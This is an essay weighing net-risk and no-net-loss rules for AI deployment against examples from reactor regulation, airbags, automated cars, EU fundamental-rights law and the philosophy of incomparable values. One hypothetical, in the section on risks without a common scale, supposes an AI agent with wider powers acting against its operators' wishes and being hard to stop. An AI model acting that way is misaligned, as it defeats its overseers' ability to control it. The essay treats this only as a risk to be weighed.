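If the reactor rules applied to the 30-day agent logs, the developer could not use the lower chance of a mass-casualty event to offset the 50,000 extra exposed records a year. Data breaches are common and mass-casualty attacks with AI are so far hypothetical, so the developer would be increasing a likelier harm in exchange for reducing an unlikely one. The estimate of the mass-casualty risk is also the least certain in the account.

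The cyber savings are a better candidate because cyber attacks happen every year. They still fail a like-for-like test, since preventing fraud losses is a different kind of benefit from keeping conversations private. To pass, the developer would have to offset the new leaks by reducing leaks elsewhere.

The developer might have an archive of old support chats that exposes an expected 60,000 records a year. Deleting the archive would more than offset the extra 50,000, if the developer deletes it before starting to keep the logs and doesn't later build another. If privacy law already required the deletion, the reduction would not be additional. And if the estimate for the archive might be a third too high, the true reduction could be as low as 45,000, so a cautious regulator would ask for a larger reduction. The developer would then keep the cyber and mass-casualty benefits without using either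 to offset a loss of privacy.

If the developer has nothing to delete, this rule forbids the logs even if they would prevent a catastrophe. The rule therefore makes most sense when nobody can verify the benefits. It would be harder to defend if investigators had already used such logs to stop several serious attacks.

The NRC's wording is also one-sided. It forbids offsetting an increase in common accidents with a reduction in rare ones, but it doesn't mention the opposite trade, in which a company makes a catastrophe slightly more likely and justifies it by reducing everyday harms. Other parts of the guide might stop such a trade at a reactor, including the protection of significant accident sequences and a reminder to consider risk as well as likelihood. An AI rule would need to address it directly. A chatbot that answers laboratory questions more freely could spare thousands of students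 some frustration and prevent a few accidents, while giving one terrorist the missing step in making a weapon. The everyday benefit would be easier to document than the added chance of an attack.

### What reactors have and AI lacks

The NRC never adds core damage frequency (CDF) to large early release frequency (LERF) or lets an improvement in one offset an increase in the other. It does not need an exchange rate between the two measures because they describe successive stages of essentially the same accident, in which the fuel overheats and radioactive material may then escape. AI risk categories such as privacy loss, manipulation and biological misuse have no common chain of events.

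An AI developer could use a similar arrangement within one category. For cyber misuse, it might track how often the model gives an attacker working code and how often that code leads to a successful attack. A proposal to relax refusals for professional security testers and add a monitor for suspicious accounts would resemble the generator example, because both changes affect the same path from request to attack. To estimate the second rate, the developer would still have to rely mostly on attacks that victims discover and report.

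Reactor owners also have risk models that other people have tested. Engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, industry standards specify what a model must contain, and outside experts review it. Ziosi and colleagues find that established methods from system safety and reliability engineering have been used comparatively little in frontier AI. They add that rapid technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus, and that most AI risk management standards were written for narrower systems.

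Besides being newer, AI deployment differs from plant operation in two ways. An attacker who meets a new filter tries something else, whereas a valve's failures don't adapt to the safety system. A plant also stays much the same between changes, so last year's data remain useful, but an AI developer may replace its model several times a year, and each replacement can alter the failure rates on which earlier offsets depended.

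Reactor models also have weaknesses. The NRC acknowledges that they can't explicitly account for an organisation's performance, although poor management can make many failures more likely at once. The accident record is another reason to be cautious about the absolute numbers. At least five commercial power reactors have suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is about 250 per million reactor-years, more than the NRC's guideline of 100. The comparison is crude, because the reactors differed widely in design and the three at Fukushima failed in one disaster. Estimates of a *change* in risk are often more reliable than estimates of the total, because errors common to the before and after estimates partly cancel out. AI developers could also benefit from this when they compare two versions of a model on the same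 tests.

### Updates that need a certificate

A developer can turn that comparison into a strict no-net-loss rule for a single category. Let Δ be the change in the model's failure rate from the old version to the new one. The developer tests both versions and calculates an upper bound U, using a method that gives a bound at least as high as the true Δ in, say, 95% of repeated tests. It installs the update only if U ≤ 0, so tests that merely fail to detect an increase in risk are not enough.

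Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh (2015) proposed a similar rule for reinforcement learning in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. Their algorithm evaluates a new policy, or rule for choosing actions, using data collected under existing policies. It returns the new policy only if that policy meets a chosen performance standard at a chosen confidence level, and otherwise returns no policy. The standard can be the performance of the policy already in use.

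Suppose a developer tries the same attack prompts on the old and new versions of a chatbot:

| Prompts tested | Only the new version fails | Only the old version fails | Observed change | Upper bound U | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 15 | −0.4 points | +0.4 points | Keep the old version |
| 10,000 | 110 | 150 | −0.4 points | −0.1 points | Install the new version |

The observed improvement is the same in both rows, but the smaller test can't rule out an increase. These bounds use a standard approximation. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee without this approximation, but its bound is much looser, so the developer would need about 375,000 prompts to certify the same improvement. Tighter methods exist, though a stronger guarantee generally requires more data.

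The rule also needs a cumulative limit. If each decision has a 5% chance of letting through a harmful update, and a developer proposes 20 harmful updates with independent tests, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%. A developer can reduce this by requiring more confidence for each update. For example, requiring 99.75% confidence for each of the 20 updates keeps the overall chance to 5% at most.

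With several categories, the developer can require U ≤ 0 in every one, which is close to requiring dominance and would block many useful updates. Or it can bound the weighted sum of the changes, so that a certified fall in one category can offset a rise in another. The second option is a true no-net-loss rule across categories, but it again requires exchange rates between them. A certificate would cover the statistical error in the sum but would not settle which weights to use.

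The certificate also applies only to the kind of prompts in the test. If attackers change their methods after the update, the real failure rate may rise while the certified rate stays the same. When the developer can't certify an update, the old version stays in service, even if it has a flaw that the update would have fixed.

Rare catastrophes are the hardest case. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million attempts, a tester needs about three million independent trials without a failure. The result would carry over only if the trials closely resembled real attempts, and nobody knows what a representative sample of attempted mass murders looks like.

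## Who bears the shifted risk

A deployment change can lower total risk while making some people less safe, including people who gain nothing from the change. Similarly, a builder who fills in a marsh may satisfy a no-net-loss rule by restoring an equal one 50 kilometres away, but the people who lived beside the old marsh still lose it and any flood protection it gave them.

### Two tests from economics

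Economists use two tests for changes that affect people differently. A change passes the Pareto test if it leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. It passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they pay that compensation.

Suppose a safeguard lowers Anna's expected losses by $100 a year and raises Ben's by $60. It fails the Pareto test because Ben is worse off, but it passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because Anna could pay him $70 a year and both would then be better off. It still passes if she pays him nothing, which leaves Ben's expected losses $60 a year higher.

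A net-risk total is usually like the Kaldor-Hicks test in that it doesn't require anyone to pay compensation. It falls by $40 whether or not Anna pays Ben. It can be even less favourable to Ben than the test, because it values his loss at a standard rate. If he would want $500 to accept the extra risk, the safeguard fails the test, but the total still falls.

Another limit of compensation is that nobody can compensate the dead, though an employer can pay workers in advance for accepting a small risk. Wiener notes that workers who clean up toxic waste may have accepted their risks more voluntarily than people who live near an uncleaned site, and so may have been better compensated in advance.

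The Pareto test also differs from dominance, which compares categories of harm instead of people. A scam filter dominates having no filter if it cuts total fraud losses and leaves every other category unchanged. It still fails the Pareto test if fraudsters respond by targeting speakers of a language in which it works badly.

### Airbags and children

The US airbag figures look different when divided by age. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, published these estimates for the period up to November 1996 in a notice it later reposted as *Airbag Deactivation Information* (2025).

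| Group | Effect of airbags |
|---|---|
| Drivers | 1,500 saved, 19 killed: a net 1,481 saved |
| Passengers aged 13 and over | A net 164 saved |
| Passengers under 13 | 31 killed, number saved unknown |

Wiener reports 32 passenger-side airbag deaths, all children, while NHTSA counted 31 children and one adult by mid-November 1996. NHTSA did not know whether airbags had saved any children under 13.

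According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997), the children died in fairly slow crashes while very close to the dashboard. The infants were in rear-facing seats, and most of the older children wore no restraint. Of the 21 drivers killed by February 1997, ten were five feet two inches or shorter.

Adults without seat belts benefited most from airbags. NHTSA expected them to make up more than two-thirds of the people airbags would eventually save each year. The safety standard required cars to protect an unbelted dummy in a crash test at up to 30 miles per hour. A gentler airbag would be safer for a child in a slow crash but might not protect an unbelted adult in a fast one.

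NHTSA first required clearer warning labels. In March 1997, it changed the test so that manufacturers could quickly make airbags about 20–35% less forceful on average. The Center for Auto Safety and a parents' group objected that the new test was too lenient and would cause many more adult deaths. NHTSA acknowledged that weaker airbags could give unbelted adults less protection, so the change shifted some of the risk back to them.

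NHTSA's *Air Bag On-Off Switches* (1997) allowed garages to fit airbag switches from January 1998. NHTSA had proposed letting any owner who read an information brochure have an airbag disabled. The final rule also required owners to certify that they or another user of the car belonged to an at-risk group, and to get NHTSA's approval. Most people would have been less safe with the airbag off.

A later revision, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), required airbags that were less dangerous to small women and young children and protected all occupants better in frontal crashes. The deaths of children and short drivers showed that airbags needed a new design. This was hard to see from the total, which had shown a large benefit from the start.

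### Positive risk balance for automated cars

Germany expects automated cars to have a positive risk balance, a standard that comes from the government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). The commission wrote that licensing such cars is justifiable only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". If they meet that condition, risks that engineers can't avoid need not prevent their introduction.

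The commission restricted this principle in other rules. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, and said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who aren't involved. But it said that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this lowered every road user's risk "in equal measure". It compared such programming to vaccination, where nobody knows in advance who will suffer a rare serious reaction, and everyone has an interest in lowering the overall risk of infection.

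A change passes the Pareto test, applied before anyone knows who will be hurt, if it lowers each person's risk, even though some people will suffer harm they would otherwise have escaped. Driver airbags probably lowered the risk for adults of average height, but passenger airbags didn't lower it for small children in the front seat.

Koopman and Widen (2024) observe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that discussions in the car industry typically single out positive risk balance from the commission's report. A company that uses only that criterion can approve a car that makes some road users less safe. Goodall (2014) warned in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that society might reject a system that reduced deaths in vehicles but increased deaths among cyclists, even if total deaths fell. He later gave the example of automated cars that save 1,000 car occupants and kill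 100 more pedestrians. This saves a net 900 lives, but the pedestrians bear a new risk from cars they aren't riding in.

Small choices in ordinary driving can also shift risk between groups. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) discusses a patent for a car that, when driving between a large truck and a small car, moves closer to the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more. Nobody in the small cars has agreed to this. If small cars are cheaper and poorer people tend to own them, the rule also shifts risk towards the poor.

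A stricter rule would protect each group separately. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an expert report for the European Commission, recommended that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm, even if total harm falls. This is a Pareto test applied to groups, and the car in the patent would fail it if small-car drivers counted as a category.

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) consider positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. One of their objections concerns negligence. A court would not excuse a human driver who ran a red light and killed a pedestrian on the grounds that he had driven safely for 40 years. They argue that a company whose automated car does the same shouldn't escape responsibility because its cars have halved the death rate. A successful liability claim also gives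 the victim or the victim's family some of the compensation that the Kaldor-Hicks test leaves hypothetical.

Robotaxis may have shifted risk to the Tenderloin, a small, poor neighbourhood in San Francisco. The city's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews, 11 of them around the Tenderloin. The area is one of the busiest for emergency calls, so this doesn't show that robotaxis behaved worse there, and no incident was definitively shown to have injured anyone. Still, people who need ambulances more often are more exposed to any delay.

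### The cost of waiting

Supporters of early deployment reply that people also die because of delay. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares introducing automated cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most scenarios, early introduction saved more lives, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

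Suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year and automated cars could do a tenth of the driving. If the automated cars are 10% safer, they would save 400 lives a year. If regulators wait five years for a better version, 2,000 more people would die, some of them pedestrians and cyclists.

The argument is weaker if nobody knows how safe the cars are. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that Kalra and Groves assumed the cars' safety at release was perfectly known. If the cars in the example turn out 10% more dangerous than human drivers, they cause 400 extra deaths a year instead. Koopman and Wagner acknowledge that developers can settle the question only by putting cars on the road. They would allow release on reasonable evidence, provided the developer monitors near misses and fixes their causes before deaths accumulate.

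Supporters sometimes even accept more deaths now so that the technology matures sooner. Koopman and Widen object that this transfers risk from future road users to present ones. People who die in the early years can't share in the later benefit, which may never come. The objection is much weaker for a car that is already safer for everyone.

Recent data favour the supporters, at least for one company. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared its driverless cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles in four US cities. Per mile, the cars had 92% fewer injury-causing crashes with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. On these figures, Waymo's cars did not make passengers safer at the expense of people outside them. However, Waymo's own researchers did the study, and it provides little evidence about deaths, which are much rarer than injuries.

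About one person dies for every 74 million miles that Americans drive. A company's fleet would need to drive roughly 220 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. If pedestrians account for a sixth of deaths, showing the same for them alone would take about 1.3 billion miles without a pedestrian death. Evidence for a small group therefore takes much longer to gather than evidence for the total. It is even harder for outsiders to gather because public crash reports lack figures such as miles driven, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo note.

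Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk drivers. The Law Commission, whose work led to the Act, had recommended avoiding transfers of risk to vulnerable groups. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that a software update can introduce a major safety problem. Even a fair balance of risk may therefore not last.

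### The agent logs, group by group

Keeping agent logs for 30 days reduces cyber losses by $15 million a year and exposes 50,000 more records. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent has 2 million users, each exposed record belongs to a different user, and the harm averages $180 a record. Suppose also that users receive a tenth of the savings and other potential victims of cyberattacks receive the rest.

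| Group | Privacy harm a year | Cyber savings a year | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | $9 million | $1.5 million | $7.5 million worse off |
| Other potential victims | None | $13.5 million | $13.5 million better off |
| Everyone | $9 million | $15 million | $6 million better off |

The logs produce a net benefit but fail the Pareto test, because users lose an average of $3.75 a year. The table leaves out the fall in mass-casualty risk, which would benefit both users and non-users. The developer can't charge the people who were spared attacks, but it could fund a slightly larger discount itself, which would make the average user better off.

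The average hides large differences between users. Suppose 1% of users have used the agent for medical or legal problems and would each lose $10,000 if their records leaked. The other 99% would then lose about $81 each. Every user has a 2.5% chance per year of being exposed by the extra leaks, so the expected annual harm is $250 for someone in the sensitive group and about $2 for anyone else. A $4 discount more than compensates most users but covers less than 2% of the expected harm to someone in the sensitive group.

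An account by group would therefore list the size of each group, the change in risk for each member, and whether they share in the benefits. It could also set a limit on the risk to each individual. Goodall cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who observes that radiation protection requires exposure to be justified and optimised, and also sets a maximum dose for each person. The developer could similarly cap the expected harm to any one user, and meet the cap by deleting logs of medical and legal conversations after a day. The developer would then lose some ability to trace attacks, because an attacker could disguise a request as a medical question.

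A developer that wants to know whether a safeguard works worse for disabled users may have to collect data on disability, which adds a privacy risk. And if it keeps dividing users into smaller groups, it will eventually find one that is worse off, just as dividing risks into narrower categories eventually reveals an increase. It should choose the groups before it sees the results, starting with those who get little benefit or would suffer unusually severe harm.

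### Consent and its limits

Many people would object less to the logs if users had agreed to them. A user who knows the risk and accepts it for a cheaper service has chosen the trade herself, and she may know better than the developer how sensitive her conversations are. Asking for consent can also reveal differences between users that an average estimate of harm would miss, because the people with the most to lose are the most likely to refuse.

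Clicking to accept a long list of terms is weak evidence of such a choice. The German commission wrote that drivers can disclose their vehicle data voluntarily only if they have serious alternatives. By that standard, an employee who must use the agent at work hasn't consented to the logs, even if she clicked to accept the terms. The logs also contain emails from people who have never used the agent and whom nobody asked for consent.

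Letting each user opt out of logging solves some of these problems, but it also lets attackers opt out, which endangers strangers. If 1% of users opt out and all the attackers are among them, the developer keeps logs for the other 99% and gains no security from them. An airbag switch, by contrast, mainly affects the people in that car, so NHTSA could leave much of the decision to owners once it had checked that they had a reason.

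Requiring everyone's agreement would give each person a veto. If 99.9% of the 2 million users accepted the logs, 2,000 would still refuse. Deleting the logs for their sake would expose other people to cyberattacks that the logs could have prevented, and those people haven't consented either. With millions affected, both options impose a risk on somebody who objects, so consent alone isn't enough to choose between them. Lack of consent can still be a reason against the option that places more risk on unwilling people.

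Public authority can partly take the place of individual consent. The commission held that decisions about safety risks and restrictions on freedom must be weighed through a process based on democracy and fundamental rights. A developer has no electorate, but it could publish the account, broken down by group, before it starts keeping logs, give a regulator time to object, and let users delete their data and leave.

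## Risks that cannot be put on a common scale

Some users would refuse the 30-day agent logs at any discount. One might think money can't measure the loss of a private conversation. Another might accept a price in principle but doubt that anyone knows how likely a leak is. A third might hold that the developer has no right to make the exchange, however good the figures look. All three object to calculating a net risk, but better data would satisfy only the second.

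### Why a comparison can fail

In a hypothetical example, a bank uses an AI model to screen account applicants. Under the model's lenient setting, fraudsters steal $9 million a year and the model wrongly refuses 50 honest applicants, nearly all of them immigrants. Under its strict setting, fraud falls to $5 million and wrongful refusals rise to 300. The bank knows these numbers, but it has no common unit for the two harms. It could count the wages and fees that refused applicants lose, but that leaves out the wrong of treating people as suspects because of where they were born. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that nobody can quantify the restriction of one fundamental right and compare it with the restriction of another.

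In other cases a common unit exists but the evidence is missing. Suppose a company lets its AI agent install security patches without waiting for a person's approval. Cyber losses fall by $20 million a year, but the agent's wider powers also make it harder to stop if it acts against its operators' wishes. If loss of control is valued at $10 trillion, like the mass-casualty event in the log example, an increase of 1 in 10 million in its yearly probability would cost an expected $1 million a year, and an increase of 1 in 10,000 would cost $1 billion. The change is worth making in the first case and does far more harm than good in the second, and the company cannot determine from existing data which case it is in. Ziosi and colleagues similarly consider methods for anticipating misuse immature, because what a frontier system can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the other software it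 works with.

A trade can also be prohibited even if both sides of it are measurable. The EU's AI Act bans systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A police force couldn't use such a system no matter how many assaults it proved the system would prevent.

Such bans can have exceptions. The Act prohibits employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, but allows it for medical purposes, among others. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) take this as a sign that the legislators weighed the interference with workers' rights against the possible purposes when they wrote the ban. An employer that wants to use AI to infer its sales staff's moods can't redo that weighing and reach a different result.

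Research may eventually supply a missing probability, but choosing a common unit for different risks takes a judgement about values, which research can't provide. If a ban blocks a company's plans, the company has to change them or persuade the legislature to change the law.

### Ranking without a unit

Two harms are incommensurable if no common unit can measure both. Two options are incomparable if neither is better than the other, nor are they equally good. Options can be comparable even when the harms they involve are incommensurable. If a supplier offered the bank a setting with $10 million in fraud and 400 wrongful refusals, the bank could tell that it was worse than either existing setting without an exchange rate between fraud losses and wrongful refusals.

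Incommensurable harms can sometimes be ranked even when neither option dominates the other. A setting that cut fraud by one dollar but refused 10,000 more honest applicants would be worse than the lenient one, although it does better on fraud. The philosopher Ruth Chang makes a similar point about creativity. Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, even though no unit measures creativity in both music and sculpture.

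Some people rank options without accepting any exchange rate between the values involved. James Griffin called this "trumping", where any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. A bank that considered one wrongful refusal worse than any sum lost to fraud would choose the lenient setting. Someone who holds that rights always come before money is still comparing the two, and has a definite answer.

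If two options are incomparable, however, no single unit can capture everything that matters about them. With such a unit, the option with less harm would be better, or the two would be equal.

Authors define "incommensurable" and "incomparable" in different ways. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, writes that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies it to any two options when neither is better than the other and they are not equal, and keeps "incomparable" for the narrower group of cases in which no positive relation of value holds between them.

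### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument that some options really are incomparable starts from a hard choice. Joseph Raz's example is a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly better legal career would still not seem better than the musical one. Chang named this the small-improvement argument. For a bank manager who has studied both settings, it runs as follows:

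1. Neither setting is better than the other.
2. An improved strict setting, with fraud of $4.99 million instead of $5 million and the same 300 refusals, is better than the original strict setting.
3. The improved strict setting is still not better than the lenient one.
4. Therefore, the original strict setting and the lenient setting are not equal.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other. If two bags weigh the same, adding a coin to one makes it heavier than the other. Together with the first premise, the conclusion means the two settings are incomparable.

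The comparison has to concern the same thing throughout, in this case total harm. On fraud alone, the strict setting is plainly better.

A manager who puts an exact price on a wrongful refusal would reject one of the premises. The strict setting saves $4 million and adds 250 wrongful refusals, so the two settings are equal at $16,000 a refusal. At any other price, one setting is better, so the first premise is false. At exactly $16,000, the third premise is false, because another $10,000 of savings would make the strict setting better.

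Larger changes can show whether she has such a price. Suppose she would clearly prefer the strict setting if it cut fraud to $3 million, and the lenient one if fraud under the strict setting rose to $6 million, but can't rank them in between. She then considers a wrongful refusal worse than $12,000 of fraud ($3 million saved / 250 refusals) and less bad than $24,000 ($6 million saved / 250 refusals). This range is much less precise than an exchange rate, but it is enough to settle many other proposals. If she applies the same limits elsewhere, she would reject a filter that saved $5,000 for each extra refusal.

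### Four readings of the manager's difficulty

Raz, Chang and John Broome draw different conclusions from cases like this one, and other philosophers think the manager simply doesn't know the ranking.

| Reading | How the two settings are related | What follows for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability (Raz) | They have no ranking at all | She may choose either, on Raz's view of choice |
| Parity (Chang) | A fourth relation holds, besides better, worse and equal | She may choose either and commit herself to it |
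| Vagueness (Broome) | It is indeterminate which is better | It may also be indeterminate which choice is justified |
| Ignorance | One is better, or they are equal, but she can't tell which | One choice may be a mistake, so learning more could help |

Raz's permission to choose either setting depends on what makes a choice justified. Both settings qualify if an option only has to be no worse than the others. If it has to be at least as good as the others, neither qualifies, and the manager can't justify any choice.

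The more permissive standard can allow two switches that together leave the bank worse off. Suppose the bank switches from the lenient setting to the strict one, and a year later to an inferior lenient setting with $9.1 million in fraud and 50 refusals. The manager can't rank the options in either switch, so both are allowed, yet the bank ends up with $100,000 more fraud than it started with and no fewer refusals. Broome answers that when the manager chose the strict setting over the original lenient one, she also rejected every worse version of the lenient one. She may change her mind, but only if she disowns her first choice.

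Chang argues that such hard cases are still comparable. Her argument starts with the strict setting at $20 million in fraud, which is clearly worse than the lenient setting, and reduces the fraud by $10,000 at a time. In her view, such a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so the settings must still be comparable when fraud reaches $5 million. Since neither is better and they aren't equal, they must stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". When options are on a par, a person can create a reason for one of them by committing to it, and that reason also keeps the person from switching back and forth.

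Luke Elson and others have objected that Chang's argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. The objection is serious because the argument depends on the claim that no single small step makes the difference.

Broome treats "better" as a vague word like "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle it. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that the strict setting is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the argument can't distinguish this vagueness from incomparability. Broome goes further and claims that vagueness rules out incomparability, but critics have found many counterexamples to a principle he relies on. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* disputes his claim and offers a formal model that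 allows both. If Broome is right, the manager could make "better" precise by fixing a price between $12,000 and $24,000, though no fact would make her figure the correct one.

On the fourth reading, she has not established the first premise. She knows how much fraud and how many refusals to expect, so her ignorance must be about how bad the refusals are. She could interview people the bank turned away to find out, for example, how many lost a job because an employer couldn't pay them. If her range then narrowed to between $18,000 and $20,000, most of the difficulty would have been ignorance, and the lenient setting would be better.

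If the range stays wide after she has learned everything she can, the ignorance reading becomes hard to test, because one could always say that a ranking exists but nobody will ever find it. It still makes sense for her to start with the ignorance reading, since it is the only one under which more investigation could reveal a better option. The small-improvement argument shows that her values don't give her an exact exchange rate, but it doesn't show which of the four readings explains why.

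### Scoring harm to fundamental rights

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and applies this definition to health and safety and to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, data protection and a fair trial. A post on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) argues that the result resembles product safety law more than rights protection. The most demanding duties concern what auditors can check, such as documents and quality systems, and enforcement isn't handled by an authority that can simply forbid a deployment.

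Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, describe two approaches to such cases. A rights-based approach involves determining whether somebody violated a right, and a court can find a violation without finding any damage. A harm-based approach involves estimating how likely and how severe the damage will be. If the bank scores wrongful refusals by lost wages, refusing an applicant who opens an account elsewhere the next morning scores close to zero, even though the bank discriminated against her. Malgieri and Santos object that harm scores give more weight to money and health, which are easier to measure, and miss effects on whole communities. MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues (2024) avoid part of this problem by defining harm as interference with a fundamental right.

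Orwat and colleagues object on more basic grounds that scoring a right suggests a company may suspend it to some degree. If the bank aims for a wrongful refusal rate of 1%, it accepts in advance that some applicants won't get equal treatment. The choice of score can also settle a moral question without anyone debating it. Doctors usually try hardest not to miss a disease, while criminal courts try hardest not to convict an innocent person, so one measure of error can't suit both. In their view, human dignity should also not be balanced against anything, which would make any score for it irrelevant.

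Scoring also gives companies a chance to understate their risks. The Act lists sensitive uses of AI that normally count as high-risk, but a provider can avoid that label by judging that its own system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers who also choose the scoring method end up with a lower classification than their systems deserve. They note that the Commission has presented no specific method for calculating risk. The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) is also concerned that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes. Its report, *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), is based on interviews with developers, sellers and users of AI.

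Malgieri and Santos accept much of the criticism of grading rights violations but propose grades anyway, because an authority without them would have trouble deciding which systems to inspect first. They distinguish a violation, which either happened or didn't, from an interference, which comes in degrees. Staring at a stranger in a crowd interferes slightly with his private life. Filming him there is worse, filming him through his living-room window is worse still, and filming him on the toilet is among the most severe interferences.

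They grade the severity of an interference in three ways, each as low, medium or high. The bank's wrongful refusals might come out like this:

| What assessors consider | Wrongful refusals at the bank | Possible grade |
|---|---|---|
| The law: how serious it considers the breach, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible | Breach of anti-discrimination law, reversed on appeal after three weeks | Medium |
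| Perception: how society, the affected group and individuals see it | Immigrants' groups regard it as humiliating | High |
| Consequences: effects on money, well-being and daily life | Most find another bank, and a few lose a job offer | Medium |

Malgieri and Santos don't use a formula to total these grades. They insist that people assess the interference as a whole, which is sensible because the grades are ordinal and any sum would depend on the numbers chosen for them. Their method covers severity and leaves likelihood to others. Gasiola and colleagues also read the Act as putting severity first, which would presumably stop a low probability from making a grave interference look minor.

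*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess risks without scoring them. An assessor divides a broad use, such as law enforcement, into specific ones, such as facial recognition or the evaluation of evidence. For each specific use, the assessor lists the legal duties and rights at stake and, where two rights conflict, decides which has priority in that situation. The decision is "defeasible", meaning that new facts can overturn it. The approach fits the way lawyers reason, but it is still a conceptual framework without a formal model, so two assessors could easily set different priorities.

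Courts already compare rights with other aims. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a restriction on a right needs a legal basis and a legitimate aim. It must also respect the essence of the right, be necessary, with no less intrusive alternative available, and be proportionate to the aim. The search for a less intrusive alternative resembles a search for an option that dominates. To assess proportionality, judges compare the restriction with its aim without a common unit. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered national laws on keeping everyone's phone and location data to fight crime. It held that only the fight against *serious* crime could justify such a serious interference, and that even this aim could not justify keeping everyone's data indiscriminately. Countries could require companies to keep only targeted data, and only as far as strictly necessary.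 In *Google Spain* (2014), the court held that a search engine's economic interest alone could not justify a potentially serious interference with privacy.

Both judgments compare grades of seriousness without using prices. This approach could lead to a different decision about the agent logs than a calculation in dollars would. In dollars, $15 million of prevented losses counts the same whether it comes from thousands of petty frauds or from one attack on a hospital. A court that followed the reasoning in *Tele2 Sverige* would probably reject keeping everyone's conversations in either case. It might allow keeping the logs of selected users, such as those whose accounts had already raised suspicion, to prevent the attack on a hospital but not to prevent the petty frauds. The analogy is loose because that case concerned a duty imposed by the state, and a developer that chose to keep logs would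 face different rules.

Grades of this kind can help an authority rank interferences with the same right, or match a serious interference to a serious aim. They can't be used to work out how many wrongful refusals equal a million dollars of fraud. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* adds that technical standards can't certify compliance with fundamental rights, since identifying a violation depends too much on context and requires a judge's decision.

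### Experiments on protected values

Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) tested how people react to trading money for things that many say have no price in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. In one study, participants read about a hospital administrator who could either save a five-year-old boy with a $1 million liver transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. Other participants read a version in which he could save only one of two boys. Participants thought better of the administrator if he took a long time to choose between the two boys, but worse of him if he took a long time to choose between the boy and the money, even if he eventually saved the boy.

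So people objected to the weighing itself as well as to the outcome. This is close to Raz's account of companionship. Someone offered money to leave a spouse for a month is typically indignant, and Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of such a relationship. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more, and he doesn't consider people who would accept the offer irrational. Chang objects that incomparability would then depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

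Other experiments suggest that the refusals are less firm than they sound. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) studied people who claimed they would never trade away a certain value, whatever the benefit. Many gave up the claim after the researchers asked them to think of counterexamples, and many would accept a trade if the harm was small or unlikely enough. Tetlock (2003) reviewed research in which people often accepted a trade they had found outrageous once somebody described it as a routine decision or as a tragic choice between two protected values.

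Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) found more stubborn resistance when they asked Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees about hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something they held sacred, such as land or the right of return. Adding money to the deal made people with sacred values angrier and more supportive of violence, whereas someone merely holding out for a high price would have welcomed it. These people were less opposed if the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

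None of these results shows that the options are incomparable. The manager in the small-improvement argument can't say which setting is better, and slightly improving one leaves her just as unsure. A person who angrily rejects every offer, by contrast, is sure that the protected value comes first. The people in Baron and Leshner's experiments who relented had a limit they hadn't thought about, which looks more like reluctance than incomparability. Experiments can also show how people compare two things, but not whether one is in fact better.

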